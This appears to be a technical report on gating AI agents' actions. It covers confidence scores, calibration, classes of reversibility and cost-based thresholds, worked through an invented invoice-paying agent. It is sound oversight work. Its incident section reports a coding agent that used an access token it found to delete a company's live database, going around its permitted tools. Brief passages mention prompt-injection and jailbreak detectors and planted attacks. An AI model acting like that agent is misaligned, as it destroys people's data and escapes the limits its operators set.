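# Confidence thresholds for AI agents' reversible and irreversible actions: how to set them and when to change them

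## What an action gate decides and what it needs to know

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are functions that let it run code, edit a record, send a message or move money. An action is one change the agent makes to the world through a tool, so using a tool only to read or analyse data doesn't count. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates tools that only read data or only analyse it from tools that change something outside the model. Only tools that make such changes can do damage directly.

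An action gate is a check between the action an agent proposes and its execution. Without one, an operator can either let everything through, including errors, or have a person approve every step, which limits the agent to what its reviewers have time to check. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe an alternative in which each proposal gets a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that it is right. The gate runs the action without review if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person.

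Most gates also need a way to refuse actions that nobody should approve, whatever the user intended. Review is for actions that may be proper but whose target or purpose is unclear. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard model, a second model that inspects each proposed tool call and assigns probabilities to three verdicts: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is at least as probable as each of the other two, the guard refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the sum of the probabilities of "execute" and "ask", and runs the action if the result reaches the threshold.

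Say the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The quotient is 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, so the action runs under a threshold of 0.7 and goes to a person under a threshold of 0.8. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45 the quotient is slightly higher, 0.73, and the guard refuses all the same. Lowering the threshold buys more autonomy but never unlocks a refused action. (The quotient measures the guard's leaning between running and asking. Whether it also matches the chance that the action is right is something an operator would have to check.)

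Fixed rules can decide some actions without a confidence score. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies rules that block dangerous actions unconditionally, then rules that approve low-risk ones, and leaves the rest to a person. A confidence threshold is most useful for these remaining actions, because without one reviewers would get so many requests that they would start approving them without thinking.

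People do not fully agree on which actions an agent should take without asking. Three computer-science students independently labeled all 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench* (2026), in which a model must act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.54 on whether the agent should simply act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. The labels used to test a gate are therefore somewhat unreliable, at least when they record a judgment such as "should have asked" rather than an outcome such as "paid the wrong account".

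### The invoice agent

One example will serve throughout. A company has an agent that processes supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and with the company's internal ledger, and can then do two things that change the world. It can correct an entry in the ledger, and it can pay an outside bank account. The correction is a reversible action, meaning that the operator can restore what was there before, or make it good at a small and known cost. The payment is an irreversible action: its effects cannot be restored, or only at a prohibitive cost. (Reversibility really comes in grades, and some payments can be recalled, but the two-way split will do for a start.)

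Suppose a supplier has billed $4,180 and somebody typed $4,810 into the ledger. The agent spots the swapped digits and proposes an edit, with the entry number, the old amount and the new one. The edit scores 0.93, above the company's threshold of 0.80 for ledger corrections, so the gate lets it run. If the edit is wrong and somebody notices, a bookkeeper can restore the old figure from the ledger's change log.

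A week later the invoice is due, and the agent proposes to send $4,180 to the account number printed on it. This action also scores 0.93, but the threshold for payments is 0.99, so the gate holds the payment for a clerk to review. The clerk sees that the account number differs from the one on file and phones the supplier to find out, before any money is sent, whether the supplier changed banks or a fraudster altered the invoice. If the account were on the company's list of blocked recipients, the gate would refuse the payment whatever its score.

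These scores and thresholds are invented, but the example shows why one threshold for the whole agent would be awkward. The agent would have sent the money if the threshold were 0.80, and it would have put a trivial, easily undone correction in the clerk's queue if the threshold were 0.99.

Finance departments have long had different people edit the books and release the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can bring such controls under a single identity. Separate thresholds, with human review at the stricter one, restore some of that separation.

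### What makes a score usable

Someone has to construct the confidence score, and methods for doing so differ a good deal in quality. A language model generates text piece by piece and assigns each piece a probability given the ones before it, but as Alves and Vermeersch point out, none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

Some gates use a risk score, an estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. Unlike with a confidence score, the action passes when the score is low. Product terminology makes the two easy to confuse, since a reported "confidence 0.85" may mean 85% confidence that something is wrong.

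Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a score is. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of actions that are right. If a score is well calibrated, nine in ten of the actions scored 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right actions above wrong ones, regardless of the numbers it assigns. The table below shows three different scores for each of ten invented ledger corrections, eight of them right and two wrong.

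| Correction | Outcome | Graded score | Constant score | Understated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 | right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

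The graded score is perfectly calibrated on these ten corrections. All six scored at 1.0 were right, and so were two of the four scored at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate runs the first six and sends the other four to a reviewer, who needs to stop two.

The constant score is also perfectly calibrated, because it gives every correction 0.8 and eight in ten were right. But no threshold can use it to separate the right corrections from the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.8 or below, all ten corrections run, including both wrong ones; above 0.8, all ten go to review. Anyone who knows the agent's average success rate can produce such a score without looking at the invoices. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong to 1983 statistical work on forecasters, but people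 are still tempted to look no further when a score is reported as "well calibrated".

The understated score has the opposite fault. Its values are badly off as probabilities, since every correction scored 0.4 was right, but a threshold of 0.3 would separate the corrections perfectly, running all eight good ones and holding both bad ones. Someone who reads the score as a probability might set the threshold at 0.9, which would send every correction to review.

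The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right action has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The graded score gets 0.875, the constant score 0.5 (no better than a coin) and the understated score 1.0. Another common measure, the Brier score, mixes the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, counting a right action as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better, and it splits into three terms:

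Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall success rate. To get the calibration error, take each group of actions that share a score, square the gap between the score and the group's success rate, and average over all actions. Resolution is the same average for the gap between each group's success rate and r; it is the part that reflects discrimination. For the ten corrections r(1 − r) is 0.16, and the sums come out as follows:

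- graded: 0 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.10
- constant: 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16
- understated: 0.29 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.29

The score with perfect ranking has the worst total, which is a reason to look at the terms separately.

Something similar happens with real scores. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small classifier to read a language model's internal state and predict whether its answer to a question was correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.88, but its scores were too low, and its Brier score of 0.16 was the same as always predicting the average success rate would give. They then rescaled the scores without changing their order. The average gap between score and success rate fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and the Brier score fell to 0.09. This kind of rescaling, called recalibration, can bring scores into line with actual success rates, but it cannot create discrimination, because all ten corrections would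 still share whatever number replaced the constant 0.8.

An action gate first needs scores that discriminate, meaning that correct actions tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Otherwise, it can't use the scores to decide which actions need review. Calibration then links the threshold to an expected accuracy. If payment scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.99, at least 99% of the payments that run without review are correct on average, though any single payment may still be wrong.

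Ten actions can illustrate these terms but are far too few to measure them. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. It is unrelated to confidence scores, and it narrows as the number of cases grows. In Alves and Vermeersch's data, the interval for the classifier's AUROC ran from 0.87 to 0.89 on all 10,705 test answers, but from 0.53 to 0.70 on a subset of 164. The second interval is too wide to show whether the score was fairly useful on that subset or barely better than chance.

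### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best-known measurement, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Some 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

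The word "appeared" matters in each of these findings because Claude classified the calls, using the instructions and conversation around each one. When Anthropic's staff checked by hand, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one who was not there, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The sample covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. It contains single calls without the rest of the task, and live use cannot be separated from tests. The figures could also miss some human review, because customers may check actions further downstream, where Anthropic cannot see.

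The 0.8% figure is a poor guide for the invoice agent, which pays suppliers and so takes irreversible actions every working day. Nearly half of the sampled calls were software engineering, where a long run of file edits counts as many calls, and calls that only read something presumably lower the share further. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily, and outcome records for each new kind of irreversible action would build up slowly.

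The wider trend is towards agents that change things. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked downloads of public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though Stein could not see whether anyone then ran them. Most of these action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but financial transactions were among the fast-growing exceptions.

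### Round numbers without a derivation

Operators can easily find published thresholds. AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract, Amazon's service for extracting text from documents, suggests that a threshold as low as 50% might do for archiving handwritten notes, while financial decisions might require 90% or higher. It makes sense to set a higher threshold for financial decisions, but AWS gives no calculation for either figure. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, which documents a check for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, uses a threshold of 0.7 in its sample configuration and explains it only as the minimum score that triggers the check. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* also gives 0.7, and its example is an agent that tries to wire money after a question about the weather. The default for the corresponding check in Coralogix's *Prebuilt policies* is 0.7 as well.

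The 0.7s are thresholds on risk scores, where a high value blocks, so they can't be copied directly into a gate that runs actions at or above 0.7 confidence. Even on the right scale, the threshold would not transfer well between models or tasks. OpenAI reports AUROCs from 0.813 to 0.999 for the jailbreak check, depending on which model runs it, and none of the published measures shows how any of the models performs at 0.7. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, 95% of the answers that passed a fixed threshold of 0.5 were correct on the kinds of questions the classifier had trained on, compared with 88% on six other sets of questions.

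The company with the invoice agent still has to decide three things for itself. The first is where each threshold should start, which depends on what a wrong correction, a wrong payment and a clerk's time each cost. The second is what evidence would permit a change. For example, the company should decide in advance whether three hundred payments without a complaint would be enough to lower the 0.99 threshold. The third is which confidence score to trust, because the 0.93 on that payment could have come from the agent that proposed it, a second model that checked the proposal, or a classifier fitted to the company's own past invoices.

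## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The invoice company has one threshold for ledger corrections and another for payments, and the two actions are easy to tell apart. Most agents have more tools, and for many of them it is hard to say whether a mistake could be undone. An operator therefore has to sort the agent's actions before choosing thresholds. The sorting depends only on what each action would do if it went through as requested, not on how likely the agent is to be wrong or how much harm a mistake would do.

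### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The operator can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
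| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class also takes in changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if a version history or a copy made beforehand holds the full earlier state, the operator can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without giving the operator a way to restore anything.

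Their rules amount to a short procedure:

1. Write down everything a successful call would change, including any messages it sends and any other processes it sets off.
2. Check each effect against the three conditions. If one fails, ask whether a known action would make the effect good at a bounded cost (R2), and failing that, whether a person or an outside body could repair it (R3). Whatever is left is R4.
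3. Give the call the class of its worst effect.
4. Put any call that nobody has examined in R4.
5. Record what the class relies on, such as a backup, a permission or a time limit, so that somebody can test it.

So far, this report has treated the invoice agent's R1 and R2 actions as reversible and its R3 and R4 actions as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's own software draws the line lower. By default, it refers anything from R2 up to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to the permissions the operator has already set.

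### Why the tool's name is not enough

A tool that runs database queries can look up a price or delete every customer record, depending on the query. Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect, then lower the class for particular arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool). A rule that lowers the class should describe a narrow form known to be safe, not just check that dangerous words are absent. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the database command for reading, may call a function that changes data.

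The invoice agent's payment tool has the same problem. The company can easily reverse a $4,180 transfer between two of its own accounts because it controls both, but it can't easily reverse one to a stranger's account. If the gate checks only that the action is "send payment", it has to treat both transfers as irreversible, and the clerk has to approve the internal ones too.

Reviewers can easily miss a tool argument that affects which class the tool belongs in. During a review of the class labels, an AI assistant suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. The software applied its rules correctly in all 738 test cases, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the tests can't show that the rules are right.

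Sometimes even an action's arguments don't determine whether it can be undone. In one set of browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different set-ups, which may explain why Safari's result differed. An operator who wants to treat "close tab" as restorable has to test it on the pages the agent uses.

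### Disclosure, and other people's later work

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. An operator may lower other classifications by documenting a reason, but never this one.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible) and treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Which view is right depends on the email. A correction is enough to fix a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help if the email gave one supplier's prices to another. Since a gate can't easily distinguish these cases, R4 is the safer default for email that leaves the company.

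Actions that send notifications can be hard to classify. If a record change happens to trigger an automatic notice, Waghmare and Sufi classify the change by whether the record can be restored. A reviewer who counts the notice as disclosure will put the change in a higher class.

Restoring a backup can also erase changes that someone else has made to the same file or table since it was saved. In one test, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

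The database and version-control tests had similar results. In SQLite, a small database system, dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row that somebody had since added. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, undoing "the last commit" after a colleague had committed removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. When a merge was under way, the documented undo restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge, so the registry's R1 label for that tool holds only in some circumstances.

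These cases show that an undo needs two checks, one that the mistake is gone and one that later work survived. The cases were small, artificial and chosen to test particular recovery claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The writers also took turns, so the cases don't show what happens when two people write at once.

The invoice company could undo a ledger correction fairly simply, with a reverse update that applies only if the row still holds the agent's value. In the SQLite tests, such an update restored the old figure but left the row alone if anyone had changed it since the agent did. Restoring last night's copy of the whole ledger would also erase a day of other people's bookkeeping.

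### When restorable steps add up

Suppose the invoice agent updates a supplier's bank account in the company's records, then marks that supplier's invoice as approved. Each edit can be undone on its own. Overnight, the accounting system pays all approved invoices, and the money goes to the new account. The agent never calls the payment tool, so a gate on that tool doesn't stop the payment. A clerk who compares the payment with the account on file finds a match because the agent has already changed the record.

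Leaks can build up the same way. An agent reads a confidential file, which changes nothing, and then fetches a web page whose address contains some of the file's text. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard raises to R4 any call that can send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

In a replay of 2,158 recorded runs of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the guard would have held the harmful action in all 29 runs where a planted attack had succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. A simpler rule that asks for approval before every write would have held 18 of those actions. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard made 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, all eleven extra catches depend on treating web fetches as possible leaks, and a replay can't show what the agent would have done after being stopped.

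Other designs track the whole task. *SafetyDrift* (2026) records the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its combined actions can still be undone. It then maps the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels. *CASEL* (2026) estimates each step's expected harm by multiplying the chance that the step is wrong by the consequence if it is. It can add these estimates up in a ledger, and the sum is valid even when one error makes the next more likely. *Cordon* (2026) treats the task as a single transaction and checks its combined changes before any irreversible change takes effect.

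A cruder rule may be enough for an agent with few tools. It puts an edit that feeds an automatic process in the same class as the action that process takes. Changing a supplier's bank account would then count as a payment.

### How far to trust ready-made labels

Tool makers already label some tools using the Model Context Protocol, whose hints can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to interact with the outside world. The protocol's specification warns against trusting these hints unless they come from a trusted source.

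Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers and compared them with the classes implied by the tools' hints for the 481 tools where they could verify comparable hints. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints implying a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. If the gate requires a person's approval for everything from R2 up, 61 tools would be treated differently. Relying on the hints would send 41 tools for approval that the draft classes would let through, and would let through 20 that the draft classes would hold, including 14 classed as irreversible. The hints also can't express that an action can be remedied at a cost, so they failed to match the draft class for any of the 13 comparable R2 tools.

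That comparison doesn't show which set of labels is better, because nobody has established the right answers. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance, and the only review of those labels gave them limited support. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The resulting ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The 75 of 148 is not an accuracy rate for the registry, because the sample deliberately over-represented the rarer classes and Sufi was neither independent nor working blind.

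Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, the review left only one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Mistakes in R1 matter most because an agent can make changes in that class by itself. Part of the disagreement was over who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change, which both vary between companies. A published label is therefore a starting point. An operator can raise it on suspicion, but should lower it only after trying the undo.

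### Fewer classes, or a graded score

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler scheme for a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and works with files. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve file uploads, which are always irreversible, while scrolling, which never is, runs without approval. Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because a click can open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether each click needs the user's approval. The scheme is quick to set up, but most web actions of any consequence are clicks, so it depends heavily on the model's judgment.

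*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a reversibility score between 0 and 1. Before a tool call runs, the software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, using a hand-written table of relations between tools. An undo step that restores the state exactly scores w, the table author's confidence in that entry. A step that only compensates, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores w × (1 − loss). An effect that nothing can undo scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. For example, with w at 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a cancellation scores 0.81 and just passes.

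This number rates how well an action could be undone, according to the table. It is not a confidence score, because it is the same whether the agent is right or wrong. The 979 plans that passed the gate had only four different scores (0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1), so in practice the scores are a small set of classes.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Agents scored better on their tasks with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the retail tasks, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. One variant accepted only exact inverses. The airline table had none, so this variant refused nearly every change, but it still raised the task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The experiment therefore gives no evidence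 that a graded score is better than blanket refusal. It also can't show that either one prevented harm, because task scores don't measure harm.

Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible is enough if the gate treats all actions in each group alike. The invoice company has two thresholds, so it needs only two groups. More groups become useful when the company wants to handle them differently, for example by letting the agent spend up to $200 a month on cancellation fees without asking. Even with two groups, the company should record why each action is in its group, because a change in backups or permissions can move it to the other.

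### A deleted production database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Railway, which hosted the data, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated task and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave full access to the account, and used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's API.

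If a person had deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it. The programming interface erased it immediately, with no way to undo the deletion. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's founder, Crane, began rebuilding records from payment data, calendars and email before Railway recovered the data.

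At the time, a gate should have classified this action as R4, because the customer couldn't restore the database and nothing visible suggested that anyone else could. In hindsight it was R3, because the database could be recovered with help from the hosting company's staff. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, so the data can be restored for two days. Deleting a live database still takes a service offline, though, which is why Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3.

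The same deletion could be undone by one route but not by the other, so the classification has to account for the route as well as the result. Sorting the agent's listed tools works only if the agent has no other way to act. Here the agent bypassed them using a token it had found, so a gate on those tools might not have helped.

### Ways to make an action reversible

Zhai and colleagues point out that better planning can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. An operator can instead change the tools by adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible by default, or moving the irreversible step to the end.

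The easiest way to make an action easier to undo is to save a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi lower an action to R1 if the operator has specified what to copy, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and if the software confirms the copy before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. A copy can restore only what was saved, so a copy of the ledger can't reverse a payment that the ledger triggers. Copies also may not spare reviewers much work. In the replay, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified, and the copies removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs.

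Backups also need testing. After a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, the site's owner added more backups, deletion protection and a daily test that the backups could be restored, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

Another option is to delay actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back whatever effects it can until the whole task is ready to be finalized. If the task fails, the software drops the effects it was holding and tries to compensate for reversible ones that have already happened. It holds irreversible actions until the end, provided somebody has classified them correctly.

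A delay can confuse whoever is waiting on the result. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on Railway's support forum, the user meirelon reported deleting some storage, then repeating the deletion again and again because the storage was still listed, but the deletion was queued for 48 hours. An agent could easily make the same mistake with a payment and schedule it five times. The tool's reply should therefore show that the action is queued and when it will run.

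A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. Railway's staged changes, for example, list every alteration to a project before the user deploys it. The action is still as irreversible as before, but the reviewer can see its actual effects in advance, as long as nothing changes between the preview and the real run.

### The invoice agent's actions, sorted

| Action | Class | What the class relies on |
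|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or ledger entry | R0 | The tool cannot write or send anything |
| Correct an open ledger entry | R1 | The change log has the old figure, a bookkeeper can restore it, and no outsider has used the entry |
| Correct an entry already included in a tax return | R3 | Putting it right means amending the return |
| Change a supplier's bank account in the records | R4 | The overnight run will pay into it |
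| Schedule a payment for the next day | R1, then R4 | The company can cancel it alone, and the supplier has heard nothing yet |
| Pay an outside account at once | R4 | Getting the money back depends on others |
| Email a supplier | R4 | The supplier will have read it |

The scheduled payment is the most useful row because it gives the company an undo window. If the agent schedules the $4,180 payment on Monday at 10:00 for release on Tuesday at 16:00, the company can cancel it until then without asking anyone. During that window the payment meets all three conditions for R1, unless the bank charges $15 to cancel, which makes it R2. It becomes R4 at 16:00 on Tuesday, when it is released.

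The window helps only if someone checks the payment before it closes. Otherwise the money goes out by default, and the delay does nothing to reduce the harm of a wrong payment. The company could have its clerk compare the account numbers on scheduled payments each morning with a copy of the supplier records that the agent cannot edit. Without a routine like this, it should class scheduling a payment as R4 from the start.

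Payments that go out at once are harder to reconcile with Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy. It requires a person's approval for every R4 action, whatever its score, whereas the company's threshold lets any payment through at 0.99 or above. To justify that threshold, the company would have to show that the clerk's time saved is worth more than the cost of the wrong payments that get through.

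## Deriving the first thresholds from the costs of error and review

The company can calculate its payment threshold from three quantities: p, the chance that the proposed action is right; L, the average loss if the action is wrong and runs anyway; and r, the cost of reviewing the action, mostly the clerk's time.

Suppose for the moment that the clerk catches every error. Review then costs r whether or not anything is wrong. Running the action without review costs L with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Running it is cheaper when

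(1 − p)L < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r/L.

The threshold is therefore 1 − r/L. If the confidence score is well calibrated, the gate can use the score as p.

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $4, and a wrong payment averages $4,000, of which the company recovers half. (The agent and these figures are invented.) L is then $2,000, and the threshold is 1 − 4/2,000, or 0.998. The company's present threshold of 0.99 looks too low, because a payment that only just passes it has an expected loss of $20, while a review costs $4.

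Anyone who inherits a threshold without a derivation can use the formula in reverse to find the cost ratio it implies, then judge whether that ratio is believable. A threshold of 0.99 would be right if a wrong payment cost 100 times as much as a review, or $400. The 90% that AWS suggests for financial decisions implies that an error costs only ten times as much as a review.

### Where the rule comes from

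Chow derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, and the system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. Substituting r/L for c gives the gate's threshold, 1 − r/L. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the system should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The gate therefore needs scores that put each action on the correct side of the threshold, but the scores don't have to be accurate beyond that.

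Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a threshold from the costs of all four combinations of decision and outcome. Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so the company could count in minutes of clerk time instead of dollars. But all the costs have to be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong with missed opportunities. If sending the $4,180 invoice to the clerk means missing a 2% early-payment discount, worth $83.60, the cost of review rises to $87.60 and the threshold drops to 0.956. Also entering the discount as a benefit of paying at once would count it twice and wrongly lower the threshold to 0.914.

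Elkan also points out that the loss can differ from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card transaction loses the amount of that transaction. If the invoice company loses half of any wrong payment, the threshold is 0.90 for an $80 payment, 0.998 for $4,180 and 0.99992 for $100,000. A gate with access to the amount could compare (1 − p)L with r for each payment instead of applying one threshold to all of them.

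DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to language-model agents and prove two theorems about it. According to the first, if the score is perfectly calibrated, 1 − r/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. (The uniqueness depends on some actions having scores close to the threshold. If no payment ever scored between 0.95 and 0.999, every threshold in that gap would send the same payments to review.)

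Their second theorem covers a score that equals the true chance plus a constant bias μ. The gate then behaves as if its threshold were lower by μ, and the expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. Raising the threshold slightly from a value t sends extra actions to review, and each of them then costs r instead of (1 − t)L. This reduces the expected cost if t is below the optimal threshold and increases it if t is above, so every step away from the optimum adds cost.

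For payments, scores that are too high can cost much more than scores that are too low. If the scores are 0.01 too high, a payment with a true 0.988 chance of being correct passes the 0.998 threshold, and the company takes an expected loss of $24 to save a $4 review. If they are 0.01 too low, even a payment certain to be correct scores only 0.99, so the company reviews every payment and wastes at most $4 on each. In general, overstating the scores by μ can add as much as μL to the cost of a single action, while understating them wastes at most r.

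Real scores are also biased differently for different kinds of action. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. When they contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can always do at least as well as a shared one, and often better. Separate thresholds beat a single one in their test on aerial and radar images of farmland, but they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which overstates it. The company may therefore need different thresholds for two actions with identical costs if its scores for one of them are too high.

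### Actions that somebody can still undo

For a reversible action, the loss depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Let d be the noticing share, the share of wrong actions that somebody detects while they can still be undone. Let u be the cost of undoing one and H the full harm if nobody does. Then

L = d·u + (1 − d)·H.

For a ledger correction, suppose that undoing a mistake costs $6 of a bookkeeper's time, and that a mistake nobody notices costs $200 in late fees and reconciliation. With a review still at $4, the threshold depends heavily on d:

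| Noticing share | Average loss from a wrong correction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $6.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | $11.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.93 | $19.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | $44.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | $103.00 | 0.96 |

The company's current threshold of 0.80 is about right if people notice 93% of wrong corrections, and too low if they notice 80%. Nobody at the company has measured what share they notice. People will only undo a wrong edit if they notice it, so a fully reversible edit in a part of the ledger that nobody reads needs a threshold almost as strict as that for a payment with a similar loss.

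The formula also gives the value of noticing more errors. For corrections that are right 95% of the time, raising d from 0.80 to 0.97 cuts the expected loss per correction from $2.24 to $0.59. A daily check of the change log that achieved this would be worth up to $1.65 per correction to the company. That is less than half the price of reviewing every correction beforehand, but a quick scan of a day's edits might cost even less.

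The formula doesn't account for which errors a reviewer catches. They may be the same obvious ones that somebody would have noticed after the action, whereas review is worth its cost mainly when it catches mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose people notice 80% of wrong corrections later, and a reviewer would catch only those same 80%. Review then saves the $6 undo in each of those cases but prevents none of the $200 harms. Its value falls from $44.80 to $4.80 per wrong correction, which lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.17.

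### Reviewers who miss errors

So far the clerk has caught everything. Let h be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. A reviewed action now costs r plus the loss from the errors that slip through, (1 − p)(1 − h)L. Setting this equal to the cost of acting alone, (1 − p)L, gives a threshold of

1 − r/(hL).

For the payment, the threshold falls from 0.998 to 0.996 if the clerk catches half of the wrong payments, and to 0.985 if the clerk catches 13.6% of them. It falls because review is worth less when the company still pays $4 for it but the clerk stops fewer errors. The lower threshold doesn't mean that payments have become safer, since a payment with p at 0.99 has an expected loss of $20 in every case.

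Reviewers can also block correct actions. Suppose the clerk catches half of the wrong payments but also blocks 2% of the good ones, at a cost of $50 each in late fees and apologies. That adds almost a dollar to the average cost of a review and lowers the threshold from 0.996 to 0.995.

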